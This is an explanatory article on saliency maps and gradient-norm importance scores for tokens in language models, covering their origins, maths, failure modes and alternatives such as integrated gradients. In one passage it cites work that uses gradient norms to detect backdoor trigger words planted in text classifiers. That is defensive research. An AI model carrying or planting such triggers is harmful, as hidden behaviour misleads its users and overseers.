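# Saliency maps and gradient-norm scores for tokens in language models: what they measure, how they fail, and whether they are still used

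## What a saliency map is and how it came to be applied to text

A saliency map is a set of scores for how important each part of an input was to one of a model's predictions. For an image, each pixel gets a score, and for a text, each token does, a token being a word or piece of a word. Researchers usually display the map as a heatmap, with stronger colour over the pixels or words that score high. They use it to work out what a neural network relied on. For example, a classifier may label a film review negative without giving a reason, and researchers want to know whether the word "hate" led to that label. Many methods for producing the scores use the gradient, which measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly.

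Researchers in this field have no agreed definition of "importance". In a lecture recorded by the Bau Lab (2026), Gabriele Sarti said that "saliency is a bit of a fuzzy concept overall" and that researchers deliberately leave it vague because it is so hard to formalise. The gradient itself is exact, so most of the difficulty lies in interpreting it as a measure of importance.

### Tokens, embeddings and logits

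OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken*, a guide to the company's program for splitting text, splits "tiktoken is great!" into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Each space belongs to the token after it. OpenAI estimates that an average English token is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

Each token has an arbitrary ID number. Tokens 9906 and 9907, for example, are neighbours in the list but otherwise unrelated (Anthropic's teaching page *tokens and embeddings*). A language model therefore begins by replacing each ID with an embedding, a vector of thousands of numbers that represents the token. The embeddings are the rows of one large matrix, with a row for each token in the vocabulary (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). Similar tokens get similar vectors, so "cat" lies near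 "kitten".

The model passes these vectors through its layers and then produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the only candidates after "Can you stop the dog from" were "barking", with a logit of 2, and "crying", with a logit of 1, softmax would give them probabilities of about 73% and 27%. A classifier works the same way with fewer candidates, such as "positive" and "negative".

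A saliency map explains one chosen output number, the target, which can be the logit of the predicted token, its probability, or the difference between two logits. The choice matters because a probability can rise merely when the other scores fall. For that reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, whose 2013 paper introduced saliency maps for deep image classifiers, preferred raw scores when generating images typical of a class. They also used raw scores for their maps. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) mentions an argument for using probabilities instead, which is that a probability, unlike a single logit, reflects how a class compares with the others.

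### The gradient, and the two passes that produce it

Suppose an output *y* depends on two numbers, *a* and *b*, by the rule *y* = 3*a* + *b*². At *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, *y* is 7. Raising *a* by 0.01 raises *y* by 0.03, three times as much. Raising *b* by 0.01 instead raises *y* by 0.0401, about four times as much. The gradient at this point is the pair (3, 4), the rate of change of *y* for each input. The rate for *b* is exact only for infinitely small changes, which is why the second increase is 0.0401 and not 0.04. It also changes with *b*, and at *b* = 10 it would be 20.

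In a language model, the inputs are all the numbers in the embeddings, and the output is the target. A forward pass runs the model as usual. It starts with the embeddings, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last step produces the logits. A backward pass starts from the target and applies the chain rule of calculus to each layer in reverse order, which gives the rate of change of the target with respect to every number in every embedding.

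Developers also use a backward pass to train neural networks. In training, the pass starts from the loss, a measure of the model's error, and developers use the result to adjust the model's weights. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) explains that for a saliency map, the weights stay fixed and the pass starts from the prediction. In practice, the starting point varies. The toolkit *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019) starts from the loss but computes it against the model's own answer, so the map concerns what the model predicted rather than the correct answer.

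Calculating the gradient takes little computation, with one forward pass and one backward pass for a text of any length. An alternative is to blank out one word at a time and watch how the output changes. This takes *n* + 1 forward passes for a text of *n* words (Bastings and Filippova, 2020, *The elephant in the interpretability room*), so a text of 1,000 words would need 1,001.

A pixel's brightness can change slightly, but token IDs are discrete, and moving from 9906 to 9907 gives an unrelated token. Researchers therefore take the gradient with respect to the token's embedding, a vector of numbers that can each change by arbitrarily small amounts. A slightly changed embedding generally doesn't match any token in the vocabulary, so the gradient measures the model's response to a change that no one could make by editing the text.

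### From pixels to words

The method came to text from computer vision. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with a network that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, and they began from a simpler case. Suppose the score for a class were a weighted sum of the pixel values. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of one particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

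$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score for class *c*, $I$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $b$ is a constant, and the weights $w$ are the gradient at $I_0$. For a colour image each pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, and Simonyan and his co-authors kept the largest in absolute size. They also interpreted high-scoring pixels as the ones that need to change least to affect the class score most, an interpretation that has lasted. They credited Baehrens and colleagues (2010) with a similar earlier technique.

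They took the maps to be meaningful because the bright pixels tended to fall on the object. They turned the maps into outlines of objects and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but their network had learned only from image labels, without marked object positions. Their entry from the year before had learned from marked positions and had an error rate of 50.0% on the same data.

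Two years later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015, usually cited as 2016) applied the same derivation to language in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. Because words are the basic units of text, they used each word's vector in place of the pixel. Bastings and Filippova credit them with introducing gradients to language processing as a form of explanation. They studied three recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, trained to judge the sentiment of sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The networks were small by present standards, with 60 numbers per word. One was a simple recurrent network, and the other two were versions of the LSTM, which has internal gates that control what the network carries forward.

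For each sentence, Li and colleagues drew a grid with a row for each word and a column for each of the 60 dimensions, and coloured each cell by the absolute value of its derivative. On "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stands out in all three networks, and the other rows are almost blank in the bidirectional LSTM, which processes the sentence from both ends. On the longer "I hate the movie that I saw last night", the simple network's scores are spread over words unrelated to sentiment, though "hate" is still visible.

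The third sentence Li and colleagues tested was "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The simple network correctly classed it as very negative, but its map highlighted "the plot is interesting" and gave low scores to "I hate the movie". When they ran "though the plot is interesting" by itself, the network confidently called it positive, so it must have used the first clause to classify the full sentence. Li and colleagues, whose paper brought the technique to text, attributed the map's error to the method. They said first derivatives may be only a rough approximation to what each word contributes, and may not cope with strongly non-linear cases.

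Others soon adopted the method. *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension* (2016) applies it to a classifier of polite and impolite requests on Wikipedia. In one heatmap, "please" and "could you" stand out, as expected, but "help" scores much higher, presumably because so many of these requests ask for help. A grid with a column for every dimension is hard to read, and later work mostly reduces each word to one number, such as the length of its gradient vector.

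When a model predicts the next word instead of a sentiment label, the choice of target begins to affect the saliency map. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 the opening "Can you stop the dog from", and the model continued with "barking". They then computed the map in three ways.

| Target | Word that the map brings out |
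|---|---|
| the output for "barking" | typically the word just before the prediction, here "from" |
| "barking" minus "crying" | "dog" |
| "barking" minus "walking" | "stop" |

The word "from" matters because a verb that follows it takes the "-ing" form, but "crying" and "walking" also fit. Subtracting the other candidate's output cancels much of what the two candidates have in common and leaves the evidence that distinguishes them. All three maps are for the same sentence, model and prediction.

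### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. A saliency map that highlights "hate" in "I hate the movie" is plausible because a person would expect it, but that expectation is a poor test of whether the map is faithful.

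Bastings, Ebert and their co-authors describe sentiment classifiers, built on Google's language model BERT and trained on film reviews, that learned to largely ignore the rest of a review when it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". Such a classifier might label "Dull story, wooden acting, 3 out of 10" as negative. A map that highlights "dull" and "wooden" would look right to nearly anyone, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier relied mainly on the rating. A faithful map would highlight "3 out of 10", which a reader might mistake for a malfunction. Developers need the faithful map because it exposes a shortcut that will fail on reviews without a rating.

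The early evidence from images has the same problem. Bastings and colleagues also mention a classifier that relied on watermarks to recognise horses. A faithful map for that classifier would highlight the watermark and locate the horse poorly, so accuracy at locating objects supports the maps only if we assume the classifier was using the object.

Better human performance with saliency maps doesn't show that the maps are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and would make better decisions, even though the maps had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since a person who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already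 understand the model. They also advise against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every explanation is an approximation and will fail on some input. It is more useful to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs.

Whether faithfulness or plausibility matters depends on the user. Bastings and Filippova argue that someone debugging a model needs faithfulness but not plausibility, because the model may not work in a way that matches human intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the model made the prediction.

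Researchers have become less favourable to gradient maps since Bastings and Filippova recommended saliency methods to developers in 2020. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research into the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find saliency methods useful for triage, debugging and first audits, but insufficient for explaining the internal computation. Researchers have also found other uses for the gradient. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) group the plain gradient map with attribution patching, a fast method for finding which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour. What a gradient score for a token measures is therefore a separate question from whether researchers have given the method up.

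## The gradient norm as an importance score for a token

For each token, the backward pass returns a gradient with as many numbers as the token's embedding, which can be thousands. A heatmap needs one number per token, and the gradient-norm score is the length of that gradient. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token *i*, made up of *d* numbers, and let $T$ be the target. The score is

$$s_i = \left\| \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i} \right\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{d} \left(\frac{\partial T}{\partial x_{ij}}\right)^2}$$

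The subscript 2 marks the L2 norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A token with the gradient (0.3, −0.4) scores √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, use this formula, with the logit of the predicted class as the target, as half of a method for finding trigger words that an attacker has planted in a text classifier. Other researchers change parts of the calculation, and some of the changes affect which tokens score highest.

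### Computing the scores for a next-token prediction

Sarti explains the procedure with the text "Welcome back, ladies and", which a language model will probably continue with "gentlemen". The steps are:

1. Split the text into tokens and look up their embeddings. This gives a table with a row for each token and *d* columns.
2. Run the forward pass from that table and keep the output at the last position, where the model predicts the next token.
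3. Choose the target. Sarti takes the probability of "gentlemen", and the code below takes its logit.
4. Run the backward pass from the target to the table of embeddings. This gives a table of derivatives of the same shape.
5. Take the L2 norm of each row.

```
ids    = tokenize("Welcome back, ladies and")
E      = embedding_matrix[ids]            # n rows, d columns
logits = model(E)                         # forward pass
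target = logits[last position, " gentlemen"]
G      = gradient(target, E)              # backward pass, same shape as E
for each token i:
    score[i] = sqrt(sum of G[i, j]^2 over all j)
```

The table `E` has a row for each position in the text, so a word that occurs twice gets two scores, which can differ. The program also has to compute the gradient all the way back to the embeddings. Information moves between tokens only in the model's attention layers. After the last of those layers, the prediction depends only on the vector at the final position, so a gradient taken there would be zero for every earlier token. *GRAIL* (2026), a method that uses gradient scores to weight tokens in reinforcement learning, takes the gradient before the first layer for this reason.

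*Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google tool in which a developer clicks on part of a model's response and sees a heatmap over the text before it. The tool includes the gradient norm because the score's two passes take little enough compute for interactive work with large models. Computing the score requires access to the model's internals, so someone who can only send text to a commercial model and read the reply can't do it.

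Computing a separate map for every token of a response takes one backward pass per token, so a 500-token response needs 500 passes. Sarti considers this too much computation for long responses, and his group's method first finds the few output tokens that depend most on the context and computes maps only for those.

### What the number means

Suppose someone shifts the embedding of one token by a small vector $\delta$ and leaves the rest of the text alone. With $g_i$ for the token's gradient, the target changes by about $g_i \cdot \delta$, the dot product, which multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The absolute value of a dot product is never more than the product of the two vectors' lengths. If the shift has length $\varepsilon$, then to a first approximation

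$$|T(x_i + \delta) - T(x_i)| \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon \, s_i$$

The score is therefore the largest change in the output per unit of shift, over all the directions in which the embedding could move. Take a token with gradient (−0.6, 0.8), whose score is 1.0, and shift its embedding by a length of 0.01 in four directions:

| Shift | Change in the output |
|---|---|
| (−0.006, 0.008), along the gradient | +0.01 |
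| (0.006, −0.008), against the gradient | −0.01 |
| (0.01, 0) | −0.006 |
| (0.008, 0.006), at right angles to the gradient | 0 |

Only a shift along the gradient or directly against it produces the maximum change. In a high-dimensional space, most directions are nearly at right angles to the gradient, and the typical change for a random direction is $\varepsilon s_i / \sqrt{d}$. With 4,096 numbers per embedding, that is 1/64 of the maximum. This factor is the same for every token, so an average over random directions would rank the tokens in the same order as the worst case. The rankings can differ when the shifts are not random, and replacing one word with another moves the embedding in a particular direction. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) defines sensitivity as an average, the expected change in the output distribution per unit of a small change to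 the token.

Bastings and Filippova describe the L2 norm of the gradient as a measure of how sensitive the model is to a token. This sensitivity does not show whether the model relied on the token for its prediction.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies the inequality to two prompts that mean the same thing. The next token's log-probability should differ between them by no more than the gradient norm times the distance between their internal vectors, so if that product is close to zero, both prompts should get nearly the same prediction. This ignores the higher-order terms of the approximation, which are negligible only when the vectors are close together. The paper assumes they are close because the prompts have the same meaning. Over longer distances, the limit can fail. In the earlier example, *y* = 3*a* + *b*², the gradient at *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 is (3, 4), which has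 a norm of 5. Raising *b* by 3 should then change *y* by at most 15, but *y* rises by 21. Swapping a whole word is usually a large step, so the score is a poor guide to how much editing the text would change the output.

The score also has no sign, because it is a length. A word that pushes the model towards its prediction and a word that pushes against it can both score high. In "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", a high score for "interesting" wouldn't show whether the word made the negative label more or less likely. Yin and Neubig left the gradient norm out of their experiment with human participants partly for this reason.

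Finally, the score depends on the scale of the embeddings. If a developer multiplied every embedding by 10 and had the first layer divide by 10, the model would produce the same outputs, but its gradient norms would be a tenth as large. Raw scores from two models are therefore not comparable. Embedding lengths may also vary within a model. A shift of 0.01 is 2% of an embedding of length 0.5 but only 0.5% of one of length 2, and the gradient norm doesn't account for this difference. Sarti points out that a gradient can be very high just because the number it applies to is very small. One response is to multiply the gradient by the embedding, which gives a different score, gradient×input.

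### Logit, probability, log-probability or loss

The target in the code above is a logit. Researchers also use the token's probability, the logarithm of that probability, and the loss, which for a language model is normally the log-probability with a minus sign. Let $z_k$ be the logit of candidate *k*, $p_k$ its probability, and *t* the candidate that the map explains. The rules for differentiating softmax give

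$$\nabla \log p_t = \nabla z_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k, \qquad \nabla p_t = p_t \, \nabla \log p_t$$

The gradients of the loss and the log-probability differ only in sign, so their norms give identical scores. Using the probability instead multiplies every token's score by $p_t$, which changes neither the ranking nor a heatmap whose colours are relative.

The logit can give a different map from the other three targets because they subtract the sum in the first formula, which is the average gradient over all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. If shifting a word's embedding raises every logit in the vocabulary by the same amount, the probabilities don't change. The word then scores zero with the other three targets but can score high with the logit.

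Bastings and colleagues found that it didn't matter whether they computed the gradient norm from probabilities or logits. Their classifiers chose between two labels and computed the probability by applying the sigmoid function to a single logit. The gradient of the probability is then the gradient of the logit times a factor shared by all input tokens, so both give the same ranking. This result doesn't extend to next-token prediction, where a language model chooses among tens of thousands of candidates and the probability and the logit can rank the input tokens differently.

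The choice of target also affects how scores compare between predictions. With two candidates, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1 - p_t)$ times the difference between the two logits' gradients. The multiplier is 0.27 at a probability of 73% and 0.01 at 99%. When the target is the loss, a confident prediction therefore gives every input token a small score, even if the prediction depends heavily on one word. Researchers call this saturation, and integrated gradients is an attempt to address it. Sarti shows a model writing "think outside the box", with a probability of about 50% for the start of the phrase and close to 100% by the end. Raw loss-based scores for predicting the last word would tend to be much smaller than those for predicting the first.

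The target can also be the entropy of the model's output, as Sarti suggests, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the vocabulary. The map would then highlight the parts of the input that make the prediction more or less certain, whichever token is most likely.

### Contrasting two candidate tokens

To choose one next token, a language model has to settle its part of speech, number, tense and meaning together. Yin and Neubig argue that a map for a single token mixes the evidence for all of these decisions. Their contrastive maps avoid this by subtracting the output for another candidate, which they call the foil. As a gradient norm, the score is

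$$s_i^{*} = \left\| \nabla_{x_i} \left( q_t - q_f \right) \right\|$$

Here $q_t$ is the model's output for the target token, such as its logit, and $q_f$ is the output for the foil. These invented numbers, with two-number embeddings and the L2 norm, show why "dog" stands out in "Can you stop the dog from" once "crying" is the foil:

| Token | Gradient for "barking" | Gradient for "crying" | Difference | Score for "barking" alone | Contrastive score |
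|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| from | (0.5, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| dog | (0.2, 0.3) | (−0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.36 | 0.50 |

"From" affects both candidates in almost the same way, so most of its gradient cancels in the subtraction. "Dog" affects them in opposite ways, so its contrastive score is higher than its score for "barking" alone. The gradients must be subtracted before taking the norm, because subtracting one score from the other would give "dog" only 0.22.

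A contrast between two tokens is the same whether it uses logits or log-probabilities, because each log-probability is the token's logit minus a quantity shared by all candidates. Sarti describes the method as using a difference of plain probabilities, which still depends somewhat on the other candidates.

The contrastive norm highlights the words that bear on the choice between the target and the foil, but it doesn't show which of the two each word favours. Swapping the target and the foil reverses the gradient's sign without changing its length, so the map for "barking" instead of "crying" is identical to the map for "crying" instead of "barking". Yin and Neubig interpret the norm as how much a token leads the model to raise the probability of the target while lowering that of the foil, which is slightly more than the formula supports.

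The result also depends on which foil someone picks. Yin and Neubig computed maps for common English words with each of the 10,000 most frequent vocabulary items as the foil, on 500 sentences per word. That made five million maps per target word, and they used only gradient methods because blanking out words one by one would have taken too much compute. They then grouped the foils whose maps were similar. For the target "he", one group was "she", "her", "hers" and "herself". For singular nouns, some groups consisted of plural nouns. Foils that differ from the target in the same grammatical way therefore tend to produce similar maps, so a user who cares about gender, for example, has some freedom in choosing the foil. The maps also gave possible causes for some of GPT-2's mistakes. When it produced a pronoun of the wrong gender, the words that influenced it were often a gender-neutral name,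 or names and pronouns of the opposite gender.

Sometimes a candidate answer corresponds to several tokens, because the same word with a capital letter or a leading space is a different token. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) deals with this in a study of models that label risks as HIGH or LOW. The paper adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that count as HIGH, does the same for LOW, and uses the logarithm of the ratio as the target:

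$$S(x) = \log \frac{\sum_{v \in V_H} p(v \mid x)}{\sum_{v \in V_L} p(v \mid x)}$$

Here $V_H$ and $V_L$ are the two families of tokens. The paper combines the gradient with the model's activations instead of taking the gradient's norm. This keeps the sign, so a positive score means a token pushes towards HIGH.

### Answers longer than one token

Most answers are longer than one token, so a single score needs a target that covers all the answer's tokens. Tenney and colleagues' tool runs the model on the prompt together with a fixed response, calculates the loss for each response token, and takes the gradient of the total loss over the tokens the user selected. The response can be the model's own or one the user supplies. If the user supplies it, the map relates to what would make the model write that text. In one of their illustrations, a prompt for recommending dishes leads a model to suggest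 quiche to someone who can't eat eggs. When the developer selects the whole recommendation, the heatmap shows a high score for part of a worked example in the prompt, and that example ends in a wrong recommendation.

*GBC* (2026), a method for optimising systems in which several AI agents pass text to one another, uses the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in an agent's output as its target. The logarithm of this product is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so the scores rank the input tokens in the same order as the total loss does, but they are multiplied by the product itself. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the scores shrink by a factor of about a million. Raw scores from short and long answers are therefore hardly comparable.

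Both targets combine the answer's tokens before taking the norm, so effects on different tokens can cancel. Suppose an input token has the gradient (0.3, 0.4) for the first token of an answer and (−0.3, −0.4) for the second. Its score is 0.5 for each answer token separately but 0 for the two combined. Computing a separate map for each output token avoids this and also shows how the scores change over the course of the answer, but it requires a backward pass for each output token. In Sarti's example, the prompt is about how to innovate. When the model starts writing "think outside the box", "innovate" has the highest score. As the phrase continues, the scores shift to the words of the phrase already written.

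Users may also want scores for longer units of the input, such as sentences. Tenney and colleagues add up the scores of the tokens in each sentence or paragraph. This sum bounds the change in the output when every token in the unit shifts by $\varepsilon$. It also tends to favour long sentences, because they have more tokens. They acknowledge that this could mislead users but report, from anecdotal evidence in a few uses of the tool, that it was not a major problem in practice.

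### L2, L1 or the plain mean

The L2 norm is one of several ways to reduce a gradient vector to one number. The L1 norm adds up the absolute values, and the plain mean averages the numbers with their signs. Three tokens with two-number gradients show the difference:

| Token | Gradient | L2 norm | L1 norm | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| B | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
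| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.1 |

Both norms put C first, A second and B last. The mean puts A last and ties B with C, although C's gradient is seven times as long as B's. C's mean is only (−0.6 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.1 because the −0.6 cancels most of the 0.8. The mean measures the effect of raising every number in the embedding by the same amount. If both numbers rise by 0.01, the output rises by 0.002 for B and for C. There is no reason to single out that direction, because it doesn't correspond to any particular change of word.

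Some published work has nonetheless used the mean. Bastings and colleagues describe a paper on finding flaws in training data that adopted the mean, citing an earlier study, and they blame that choice for the paper's very poor results with planted shortcuts. In their own tests, the mean performed badly, and L1 and L2 did about equally well. Sarti mentions the sum of the gradient's numbers as a common way to keep the sign. The sum is the mean multiplied by *d*, so it ranks tokens in the same order and has the same cancellation problem.

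The L1 norm also has a worst-case meaning. It limits the change in the output when each number in the embedding can move independently by up to $\varepsilon$, whereas the L2 norm limits the change when the whole shift has length $\varepsilon$. The two norms can rank tokens differently, depending on how each gradient is spread across the embedding's dimensions. Gradients of (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.7) have L2 norms of 1 and 0.99 but L1 norms of 1 and 1.4, so the first token scores slightly higher under L2 and the second scores much higher under L1.

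A theoretical reason to prefer L2 is that it measures length, which rotation preserves. A developer could rotate the embedding space and have the first layer rotate it back, which would change the L1 norms but not the L2 norms or the model's behaviour. In practice, Yin and Neubig use L1, as does *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) when it restates their method. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* notes their choice but uses L2. Sarti calls L2 probably the most natural option but says there is no consensus.

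*GRAIL* multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and takes the L2 norm of the result. Unlike the plain gradient norm, this score accounts for the size of the embedding. It still has no sign, and it depends on the choice of axes, as the L1 norm does.

### Normalising across tokens

Researchers often rescale the scores before they display or compare them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, divide each score by the total so that the scores for a text add up to one, which lets them compare methods that produce numbers of different sizes. Das and colleagues divide by the mean score in the text, so a token with a score of 3 is three times as influential as the average token. For tokens A, B and C, the L2 scores become:

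| Token | L2 score | Share of the total | Multiple of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 30% | 0.91 |
| B | 0.14 | 9% | 0.26 |
| C | 1.0 | 61% | 1.83 |

Normalising divides every token's score by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. It also removes any factor the scores share, so the loss, the probability and the log-probability give the same normalised scores, and multiplying every embedding by 10 has no effect.

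The overall level is also lost. If all three scores were a thousand times smaller, the table's last two columns would not change, and a reader could not tell that the output barely reacted to any token.

A token's share also falls as the text gets longer. Adding 100 unimportant tokens that score 0.14 each, the same as B, would cut C's share from 61% to about 6%, although its own score hadn't changed. This happens with real models because few tokens have a gradient of exactly zero. Sarti says that importance tends to be very spread out in long contexts, with some going to function words that hardly affect the output, though he thinks the relative sizes remain informative. Dividing by the mean avoids this effect, and in the same example C would go from 1.83 to 6.5 times the mean.

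*GRAIL* goes further and uses the scores to weight tokens during training. It takes the logarithms of the scores, rescales them to a chosen average and spread, and clips the resulting weights to fixed limits so that no single token dominates the update. Tokens above the upper limit all get the same weight, however far apart their original scores were.

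## How the gradient norm differs from other importance scores

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding. But to explain a particular answer, researchers often need to know how much each token actually contributed to the output. People call both quantities "importance", but the two can rank the same inputs in opposite orders.

### Sensitivity and contribution

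*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference between a gradient and a contribution with an example of two investments. A model predicts the capital in ten years as 1.05 times the first investment plus 10 times the second. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so an extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much as an extra dollar in the first. If someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the predicted capital is $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. Changing the amounts invested would change these contributions but not the gradient.

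In a regression model studied in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024), the plain gradient consistently gave each variable with a linear effect a score of about 1, whatever the variable's value. The paper concludes that plain gradients are unsuitable for measuring a feature's individual effect on a prediction.

Bastings and Filippova adopt Ancona's distinction and call the two quantities sensitivity and saliency. "Saliency" is also the name for the whole family of maps, so "contribution" is clearer for the second. Finding the smallest change that would flip a classifier's label requires sensitivity, while explaining why the classifier called a particular review negative usually requires contributions.

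### Gradient×input

The simplest contribution score is the dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding:

$$c_i = \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i} \cdot x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_{ij}}\, x_{ij}$$

The three tokens from the comparison of norms now need embeddings as well as gradients:

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, −0.4) | (4, 3) | 0.5 | 0 |
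| B | (0.1, 0.1) | (2, 3) | 0.14 | 0.5 |
| C | (−0.6, 0.8) | (1, −0.5) | 1.0 | −1.0 |

A's norm is well above B's, but A's product is 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, because its embedding is at right angles to its gradient. A's norm is 0.5 because moving its embedding along the gradient would raise the output. Making the embedding longer or shorter without turning it would leave the output unchanged, to a first approximation. C has the largest score by either measure, but only the product shows that C counts against the target.

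Gradient×input estimates how far the output would fall if a token's embedding shrank to zero. Shrinking the embedding by 1% lowers the output by about 1% of the score, and the estimate assumes the output keeps falling at that rate. The score takes the same forward and backward pass as the gradient norm, but it stays the same if the embeddings become 10 times as long and the gradients a tenth as large.

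The estimate fails when the slope changes on the way to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this function of one input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

A function *f* that rises from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and then stays at 1 has a slope of 0 at *x* = 2. The gradient norm and gradient×input are therefore both 0 there, even though setting *x* to 0 would lower *f* from 1 to 0. A classifier can saturate in the same way when a review has so many negative words that slightly changing any one of them barely affects the output. Each of those words then scores close to zero, even though together they determined the label.

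### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and his co-authors dealt with saturation by averaging the gradient over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, to the real input $x$:

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i') \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial T}{\partial x_i}\Big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\Big)\, d\alpha$$

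With a baseline of 0, the function above has a slope of 1 over the first half of the path to *x* = 2 and 0 over the second half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

The method answers the question of how the difference between the model's output on the real input and its output on the baseline divides among the tokens. The scores add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness:

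$$\sum_i IG_i = T(x) - T(x')$$

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Contributions that add up to a known total can be read as shares of it, but a gradient norm of 0.5 is not a share of any total. For a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, Sundararajan and colleagues could report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%. In a classifier that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, they found that the word "charles" pushed the prediction towards a yes/no answer, a correlation that a developer would want to remove.

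In practice, a program adds up gradients at regular steps along the path, running a forward and a backward pass at each step. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. If the scores don't add up to the difference in outputs, as completeness requires, the user can increase the number of steps. The number of steps doesn't depend directly on the length of the text.

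The user also has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that gives a prediction near zero and carries no signal. They use a black picture for images and all-zero embeddings, which correspond to no word, for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so zero is the limiting case. Bastings and Filippova mention another option, repeating BERT's [MASK] embedding.

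The scores can change completely with the baseline, as the saturated function shows:

| Baseline | *f* at the baseline | Score for *x* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three scores satisfy completeness, so a user can't rely on it to decide which baseline is right. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) left integrated gradients out of their comparison in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* partly for this reason. They point out that someone explaining a real prediction usually has no correct answer to tune the baseline against, and that earlier work on images found a zero baseline could be a poor choice.

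Integrated gradients can mislead even with a sensible baseline. Suppose the output is min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Since *x*₁ is always the smaller along the straight path, it gets the whole score of 1 and *x*₂ gets nothing, even though the output would be 0 without *x*₂. An older method from economics, by Shapley and Shubik, averages over every order in which the inputs could be added one at a time and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective".

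### Occlusion

Occlusion removes a token, runs the model again and records the change:

$$o_i = T(x) - T(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without token *i*. The score, which many papers call leave-one-out, measures how the output would differ if the token were missing. It needs no gradients, so you can compute it from a model's output probabilities alone, but it takes an extra forward pass for every token.

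On the saturated function, occlusion gives *f*(2) − *f*(0) = 1, the same as integrated gradients from 0. Ancona and colleagues show that both methods multiply an input by an average gradient. Occlusion averages the gradient as one input moves from zero to its real value while the others stay at their real values, whereas integrated gradients moves all the inputs together.

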